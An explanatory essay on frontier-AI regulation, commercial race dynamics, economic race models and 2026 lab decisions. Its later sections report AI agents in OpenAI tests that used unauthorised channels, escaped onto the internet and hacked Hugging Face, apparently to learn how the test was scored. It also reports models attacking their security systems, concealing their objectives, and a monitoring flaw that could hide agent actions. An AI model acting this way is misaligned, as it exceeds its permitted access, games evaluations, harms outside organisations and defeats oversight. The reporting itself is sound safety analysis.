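# Profit incentives, open science and the regulation of AI

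## How profit and open science bear on AI regulation

AI safety regulation consists of the laws, official standards and formal agreements that governments use to try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Its newest parts single out frontier developers, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. These companies are hard to regulate for two reasons. They earn money by building powerful systems and releasing them quickly, so a rule that slows a release reduces their sales. They also grew out of a science whose members expect to publish their findings and choose what they study. A rule that keeps a finding or a model from the public conflicts with that expectation and may hold back useful research, including research on safety.

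Most of the harms at issue come either from people misusing a model or from a model acting in ways that nobody intended. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a case of misuse that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A hacking group, which Anthropic described as sponsored by the Chinese state, manipulated the company's coding tool in an attempt to break into roughly 30 targets and succeeded with a few. Anthropic also warned investors about unintended behavior in its prospectus, the document that a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. It said in October 2026 that increasingly autonomous systems could take harmful actions at scale with no human involved, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

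### What regulation tries to control

Regulators can step in at several points in the life of a model. The earliest is training, the long computation that produces the model's weights. Whoever holds these numbers can run and alter the model. Nobody knows for certain what a model can do before training ends, so lawmakers use the amount of computation as a stand-in for danger. It is easy to count but tracks capability only roughly. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

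A company can use a new model for its own coding and research before any customer has access to it. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including its safety research. By Nolan's account, the company added that misbehaviour by those models could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. A law that applies only after a product is released to the public would not cover this internal use. Toh (2026) argued in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, that safeguards must cover risky uses behind closed doors as well as public releases.

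When a developer releases an AI model, regulators can demand tests, incident reports, or a safety framework, meaning the developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. The developer usually still decides whether to release the model. Anthropic says it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that it will spot every capability it ought to restrict, NDTV Profit reported. It also concedes that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

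Publication is the most delicate point of control because the regulator is dealing with knowledge rather than a product. Much AI work is dual-use research, meaning that its results can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. A paper that explains how to bypass a model's safeguards helps both the engineers who repair them and the people who want to defeat them.

As of December 2026 the main rules are these:

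- The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models (models that can serve many different tasks) to document them and publish a summary of their training data; providers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.
- California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers.
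- New York's RAISE Act will place similar duties on large developers from January 1, 2027.
- Illinois' SB 315 is a further state measure on frontier developers.
- The White House accord of September 29, 2026 commits six technology companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported that month.

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, as Keith noted on December 2 (*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two authors, is rewriting it, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

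### Papers, code, weights and services

"Releasing" a model can mean quite different things. A developer that publishes a paper describes a method, but readers still need data, skill and a great deal of computing power to rebuild what it describes. Publishing the code saves readers some of the engineering, but they still have to pay for training.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and code are public. Users can run it on their own machines and train it further. This training can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

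A closed model, by contrast, is one that outsiders can use only through the developer's own service. The developer keeps the weights, can monitor use, and can refuse a request or close an account. This gives the developer considerable control, but it often acts after the misuse has happened. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

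There are many positions between full openness and secrecy. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divide the choice into what a developer releases, when, and to whom. A developer can vary the timing through staged release, publishing a model or result in steps and watching for misuse in between. It can vary the audience through tiered access, giving users different degrees of access according to who they are and what they need. Before either, a laboratory can check a result for possible harm, which is called pre-publication review. Google said in 2019 that it generally sought to share its research, but only after reviewing the potential for abuse.

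### What frontier AI costs, and why delay is expensive

Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and serving it to customers takes more. Anthropic's accounts give the clearest view of the costs and revenue involved, because in November 2026 it became the first frontier developer to list on a stock exchange. In 2025 it spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity and took in $4.6 billion of revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reported that by the second quarter of 2026 revenue exceeded computing costs, at $11.6 billion against $5.6 billion. These company-wide totals do not show the cost of any single model.

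Most of Anthropic's income comes from customers who pay based on how much they use its models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Anthropic reported in a filing that its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about half of it from the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). OpenAI also sells subscriptions to ChatGPT and has begun to carry advertising.

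OpenAI's figures are less certain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the third-quarter revenue figure of $10 billion to an unnamed person familiar with the matter. It adds that OpenAI declined to comment and that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. The reported operating loss of $10.9 billion for the same quarter also comes from one unnamed source, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Larger numbers in the press are usually annualised rates, which extend a recent pace of sales over a full year. One unnamed source put OpenAI's rate at $50 billion in October, with $70 billion projected for the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

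The technology companies that build the data centres spend far more than this. After their third-quarter results, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected combined capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, according to the analyst Fitzgerald (2026), whose *Follow the CAPEX* uses the companies' own guidance. The spending is a strain even for them. Google, Meta and Amazon all had negative cash flow in that quarter, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

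Spending on this scale explains why a few months' delay matters so much. Anthropic has disclosed about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within twelve months of September 30, 2026, as Asianet Newsable reported. Anthropic must pay much of the total whatever happens. Tully examined seven contracts worth $630 billion in total and found that 70% by value were non-cancellable. An arrangement with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

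If a safety test delayed a new model by three months, Anthropic would still owe more than $9 billion for that period under the SpaceXAI arrangement alone. It could use the same chips to serve older models or train the next one, so it would not lose the whole sum. But it would lose the extra use that the new model would have attracted, and perhaps some customers who move to a rival and stay there. Anthropic's costs are largely fixed, while its income rises and falls with use. NDTV Profit reported that the company had warned that slower growth than it expects could strain its cash and raise the risk of default.

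Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic's share sale raised about $79.4 billion for the company before fees, and the company said it would spend some of the money on computing. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares in a separate deal. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) pointed out that several of them sell chips or cloud services, so they also stand to gain as suppliers if Anthropic expands.

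Accidents are bad for business, so developers have some commercial reason to be careful. That reason weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Any damage beyond that is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. Much of the economic case for regulation starts from this problem. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

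### What science expects

Scientists are expected to publish their results, give others enough detail to repeat the work, and choose their own questions. These expectations are older than AI and mostly have no legal force. Academic freedom is the freedom of scholars to choose their questions, pursue them and publish what they find. AI researchers are strongly attached to openness. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite the backlash among researchers against a new journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, because readers would have to pay for access. They also note that many leading conferences were moving towards open peer review and demanding that authors release code and data.

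If one laboratory finds a way to detect deception in its models, other companies can use the method to protect their own users only once they can read about it. Publishing safety research also lets legislators and the public learn of a danger from someone other than the company that sells the product.

AI developers test their own models, so until someone else replicates the tests, a claim that a model is safe rests on the word of a firm with money at stake. A straightforward replication needs the model, the data and the source code, and Whittlestone and Ovadya observed that even in 2019 AI researchers often did not publish all three. The need for replication has probably grown since. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, in part by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow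 human intentions may decline as a result. A second team using different methods would be a useful check on such measurements.

Researchers who are free to choose their questions can study what no company has reason to fund, such as the harm a profitable product does. They can also pursue work that makes models more dangerous. Medicine handles a similar problem through review boards, which assess proposed studies for risks to participants. Whittlestone and Ovadya consider an early risk assessment of this kind for AI, but they point out that much AI research develops general capabilities with many possible uses, so a reviewer may have little information for judging the risks at the start.

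### Three conflicts

Profit conflicts with regulation most plainly over speed. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the release of new capabilities. His company then released a new model, Opus 5.5, to keep pace with OpenAI after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). That motive is the newspaper's interpretation, but it is consistent with thezvi's reading of the prospectus, which is that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. A company in that position may sincerely want a rule that binds all its rivals and still compete on speed until one exists.

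Open science and regulation conflict over what the public may see. The Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI, a statement of principles from 2018, includes a principle that it is prudent to restrict open access when misuse of a system is likely and would endanger public health or safety. It also includes the principle that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all". Whittlestone and Ovadya use these principles to show that people who accept both ideals still have to decide which takes priority in a particular case.

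Profit and open science also conflict, since a company that publishes its methods gives them to its competitors. Safety concerns give companies a respectable reason for secrecy. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing "concerns about malicious applications". Some researchers supported the decision, but the computer scientist Zachary Lipton suggested that it was either futile or a media strategy to create hype. Outsiders could not settle the question, because only OpenAI had the full model and its own account of the danger was the main evidence. Whittlestone and Ovadya therefore wanted established procedures and institutions to govern such decisions, so that laboratories could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse to hoard their advances.

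## Economic models of competition and safety

A company that spends longer on testing gives its rivals time to overtake it. Economists study this problem with game theory, working out what each competitor would do if it chose the best response to everyone else. The models are simple, but economists can use them to trace how a commercial race might lower safety and to identify which changes to the race would raise it.

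### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The teams differ in capability, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

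A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much teams mind a rival winning. At e = 0, teams do not care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. For a company, e can stand for the profit it loses by coming second.

Suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. The leader's choice of s then follows in four steps:

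1. To overtake the leader, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − D.
2. If it does so, it wins, and its AI works with a probability of about s − D. That is also its expected payoff.
3. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the second team values that success at 1 − e. Its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
4. Staying behind is at least as good as overtaking when s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

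The leader wants its AI to work, so it chooses the highest safety level that does not tempt the second team to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues give this level as s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. For example, if D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. The second team can expect 0.2 from staying behind and no more than 0.2 from overtaking, so it has no reason to try.

| How much teams mind a rival's winning (e) | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.2 | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.1 |
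|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 50% |

Halving the lead (D) halves the leader's safety in every row. Shared research can therefore make a race more dangerous. If the leader publishes a method and its rivals copy it, D shrinks and the leader takes fewer precautions. But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing discoveries among the ways to build trust, which would lower rivalry (e). If sharing halved both D and e, safety would stay the same. Safety would rise only if sharing reduced e by a larger proportion than D.

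The paper does not model regulation, but the same arithmetic can be used to estimate the effect of an enforceable safety minimum. With D = 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2. If a law stopped every team from going below 0.6, the leader could raise its safety to about 0.8 and still win. The chance of disaster would fall from 80% to about 20%. If a capable rival were outside the law's reach, the leader would again have to cut safety to stay ahead.

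### What teams know, and how many compete

The formula D/e applies only when capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues also analyze the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where no team knows even that. The results depend on µ, the highest capability a team can have. When µ is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give a 0% chance of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if every team knows all the capabilities. Ignorance makes teams cautious because they cannot tell whether cutting safety would win them the race or only add risk to a race they would have won anyway. Public knowledge raises the risk further because a leader that can see a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead.

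This ranking can change. With e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own capability. The claim in the paper's abstract that danger increases with what teams know about each other is therefore not true in general.

This result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption in a model of two states racing for a military technology. They add a measure of decisiveness, which is how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. When the race is perfectly decisive, they get D/e again. When luck matters more, cutting safety improves a state's chance of winning less, and both sides take more precautions. In one of their examples, public knowledge is more dangerous only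 when decisiveness is above 6, on a scale that starts at 0 and has no upper limit.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits their model, but they did not test the model on a full set of technology races.

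More competitors usually mean more danger. In the public case, the average gap between the best two teams is µ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams, so races with more teams tend to be closer. With e = 1 and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. More teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

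*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In the model, if the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm might prefer that nobody built AGI and still race, because dropping out would leave it exposed to a disaster caused by a rival. Spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms also shifts resources from safety to speed in the model.

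### Harm that the developer does not pay for

In the race model, each team's payoff from a disaster is 0, no matter how many outsiders it harms. That harm is an externality, and it would exist even if only one company were developing AI. Liability law is meant to correct this by making companies pay for the damage they cause, so that they consider it before they act.

A company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, for an expected harm of $10 billion. A firm worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is $1 billion. Spending $3 billion to remove the risk would therefore benefit society but lose the firm money. Doubling the possible harm to $2 trillion would not change the firm's decision. The gap between the expected harm and the firm's expected loss narrows as companies grow. A firm worth $900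 billion would face an expected loss of $9 billion and would pay for the safety measure if it expected a court to hold it responsible.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that companies may give extreme risks too little weight for this reason. Compulsory insurance could help, since insurers would charge riskier companies more in advance, but insurers can cover only limited losses too. Some social harms are too diffuse for a court to blame on one company. If AI-generated text makes people trust online sources less, for instance, many developers will have contributed and no single victim will have an obvious claim.

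### When safety is profitable

The same three authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that the pursuit of profit can also favour safety. Customers who can judge a product's safety will pay more for a safe one or avoid an unsafe one. Accidents damage a company's reputation and lead to lawsuits. Regulators can fine a careless company or impose burdensome rules on the whole industry. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years therefore has reason to invest in safety even if its only goal is profit.

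Askell and colleagues' best evidence comes from other industries. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not generally compete by abandoning safety. The researchers think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have together raised the minimum level of safety a drug company needs to do business. They add that being first is not always an advantage, because a later entrant can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and face clearer rules. If that is true of AI, companies have less reason to rush.

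The argument is strongest when the harm falls on the buyer. A business whose AI coding tool deletes its files can cancel its contract, warn others and sue. But buyers often cannot judge a complex model before they use it. Askell and colleagues point out that waiting for accidents to reveal the risk is a poor method when an accident could be irreversible. A developer may not understand the risk either, in which case it will unintentionally underinvest in safety.

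The argument is weakest when the harm falls on third parties. Courts buy software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, but it is the defendants who suffer from a biased prediction. Buyers of facial recognition may want the surveillance that others fear. In such cases a safer product can be worth less to the customer, and competition for customers will not produce it. Askell and colleagues say this is why Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition. They are also cautious about regulation, because officials need a detailed understanding of the technology and AI companies can move abroad.

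Some people hope that a commercial safety industry could fill part of the gap. If developers and their customers need evidence that a model is safe, other firms can make money by selling tests, monitoring tools, security and insurance. A specialist can spread the cost of its expertise over many clients, and an insurer loses money when it overlooks a danger. One respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, proposed that developers form a jointly owned insurance company, through which they would police one another and set minimum standards. The respondent argued that developers would have a motive to do so because an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would bring a public and regulatory backlash.

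A safety industry still needs someone to pay for it. Developers will buy tests that help them sell to cautious customers and insurance against claims they expect to face, but they have little commercial reason to buy protection for strangers who cannot sue them. A law requiring tests or insurance would create that demand, so the industry depends on regulation to cover the harms that markets handle worst. Letting developers choose and pay their own testers also creates a conflict of interest, because a tester that fails too many models may lose clients.

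### Sharing and restraint in newer models

Better safety tools can also lead developers to speed up, which offsets part of the benefit. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers that divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. If safety research became 25% more productive and the developers kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to 63%. But the developers respond by putting more computing power into capability research, so the chance falls only to 66%.

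Gan separates two reasons that AI developers race. The commercial prize tends to go to whoever arrives early, and a developer that slows down bears the full cost of its delay while its rivals share the reduction in risk. The model covers the period between AI that can automate the engineering of machine learning and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing developers get through this period in 18 months. If they jointly set a common limit on capability research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. Compared with racing, removing only the contest for the prize would lower the chance of catastrophe to 12%, and removing only the problem of shared risk would lower it to 33%.

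These numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that developers would race at the assumed speed. The model is therefore not evidence that real developers race that hard. The benefit also depends heavily on the starting risk. If the risk from racing is 25% instead of 75%, the joint limit lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

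In the same model, if only one developer slows to the joint pace, risk falls by just 27% of the amount that a limit on all three would achieve. Its rivals slow somewhat but keep racing. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, and Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, although its audits could lower risk by increasing safety work.

In Gan's model, if every developer published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the joint pace. The earlier result that a smaller lead means less safety rests on a different assumption about what happens once capabilities are equal. In the race of Armstrong and colleagues, a team can still win by taking fewer precautions than an equally capable rival, so a lead of zero means no safety at all. Gan's ideal case assumes that all developers advance together and nobody can win by rushing.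 Real publication falls between the two, because developers publish late and keep some research private. Foreign rivals can also read the results, which Gan leaves out of the model.

Models of rivalry between states are another reason to treat the effect of a smaller lead as unsettled. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states deploy a technology before they have learned to control its risks. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it finds that a larger gap is more dangerous between bitter enemies and less dangerous between milder rivals. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The concession the leader gets for sharing can matter as much as the reduction in its lead.

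Companies may also be able to slow down without a law. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. When the more capable firm goes beyond what safety knowledge can handle, it exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can either race or advance no faster than safety knowledge does ("pace").

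Holding back has a different price depending on what the other firm does. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the top speed. If both firms give up half their speed, each loses growth at a rate of ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If one slows down alone, it loses ½ × 2 = 1. The danger of racing has to outweigh these losses:

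- Below a disaster rate of 0.5, the firms cannot sustain restraint.
- Between 0.5 and 1, they may end up either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 1, a firm does better to slow down even if its rival races, so permanent racing by both is no longer stable.

When the disaster rate is in the middle range, both firms would earn more by pacing together, but neither can bring that about alone. A regulator or a credible agreement could achieve the most here, since it would only have to make each firm confident that the other will hold back. When the disaster rate is low, firms that consider only their profits will race, even if the harm to everyone else would be enormous.

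Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model because by the time rivals see a system that a company has been using internally, the company has a lead they cannot easily undo. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour making internal progress visible, for instance through outside evaluators who work inside the company. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge could be dangerous because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other over time and respond to a broken promise by speeding up, so knowledge helps them keep one another in check.

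In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can lead firms to deploy AI too early, to gain the advantage of being first to market, or too late, because they wait to learn from a rival's experience.

### From models to real companies

Nobody has measured e, how much a company minds losing, for Google or OpenAI, and it cannot be derived from a model. Outsiders can compare the test scores of released AI systems, but the lead that matters may be in systems that companies have not yet shown. Without these values, D/e cannot be used to calculate the chance that a real release will end in disaster. An 80% risk in the table is a result of the numbers put into the formula, not a forecast.

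The economic models also assume the trade-off that they analyse. Some safety work delays a product, but work that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably can make it more useful and easier to sell. Representing safety as a single number obscures this difference. The models also do not establish what companies want. Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only about profit in order to study a bad case, but say they do not find this plausible, because the people who run and staff companies also care about how their products affect others.

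Experiments can test whether people behave as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices and chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. That fits the race model, in which the second team takes fewer precautions than the leader. But the participants had no board, legal department or customers who might leave after an accident, so companies may behave differently. Companies' actual decisions can also be hard to interpret, because a developer that postpones a release may be acting on a worrying test result or may be short of chips.

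## What companies did when safety cost them revenue

Anthropic and OpenAI both had to choose between safety and speed in 2026. Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop training models it could not make safe, and gave competition as a reason. OpenAI stopped part of its training twice and cancelled a model it had planned to release.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The framework set out capability levels and the safeguards each level required. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic repeated its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic would pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This commitment did not depend on what other companies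 did.

Anthropic removed it in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), delay now depends on competitors. It also applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic commits to delaying such a model in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
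- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies in a close race against a careless rival. The first commitment resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take only as many precautions as the size of its lead allows.

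Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If one careful company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for, so it dropped the promise before the promise had forced it to pause.

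Anthropic told Business Insider that its decision to ease its AI safety restrictions reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

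GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard in the new version. The company also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. But the blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes a common view among close observers that Anthropic had broken its commitments and that its future efforts would not interfere much with its business plans. Anthropic has revised the framework several times since, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated July 8, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

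Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that competition left Anthropic no choice, and that OpenAI responded to the same pressure by cutting the time it spent on safety tests before release. "No choice" is too strong, because a few months later OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and later released a leading model. That does not show that a company could survive a year-long pause, which is closer to what Anthropic feared.

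### Staff who left

Some employees have resigned over this pressure. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". His account is valuable because he saw the company's decisions from inside, but outsiders could not check it against internal records. He then joined Anthropic, a direct competitor.

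Other departures are less clearly tied to profit. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported that month. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, connects the resignation with safety concerns going mainstream. The warning alone is weak evidence that commerce overrode safety, because a researcher can hold that fear about a company that puts safety first.

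The need to recruit can also push companies towards caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do.

### The Hugging Face attack and the first pause

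In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models running as agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. It had reduced their safeguards for the test. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents had communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. It attributed the incident mainly to a research model that it used only internally. The agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

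METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined it. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring system worked.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20. The same day, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The attack had been public for four days before OpenAI stopped anything, but OpenAI had only just learned that it was responsible.

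OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

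OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not say how much they cost. One continuing expense is the use of other AI systems to monitor its models during training and testing, which OpenAI estimated adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. The pause applied to research and training, so OpenAI could keep selling its existing products.

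A second decision affected a future product more directly. On August 7 OpenAI said its unreleased model Astra might have critical hacking ability and that it was slowing the model's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of such concerns. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. On September 1 OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" rating, meaning Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. AFP reported that the release began two days later, initially for selected customers. OpenAI had not announced a release date before the slowdown, so outsiders cannot work out how many weeks of sales it lost.

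The extra work may have improved Astra. OpenAI built a test in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a hacking task. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own results, published while it was preparing to sell Astra.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But when OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require one, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on August 19. Twelve days later, Anthropic said in a post on improving its alignment and security that it had halted hacking evaluations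 run by outside parties and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It, too, acted after the break-ins had become public. The pause delayed part of Anthropic's training, but there is no sign that it interrupted sales.

### The second pause and the cancelled model

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and running them internally. It resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start of the pause on September 20, several days before the press reported it. But the Associated Press linked the pause to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Whether OpenAI acted before or after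 public exposure depends on which account is right.

OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to escape from its restricted systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, and some agents reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and tightened its network restrictions before restarting. It disclosed the restart on October 23, more than three weeks later. The day before that disclosure, METR and the safety group Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses they found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

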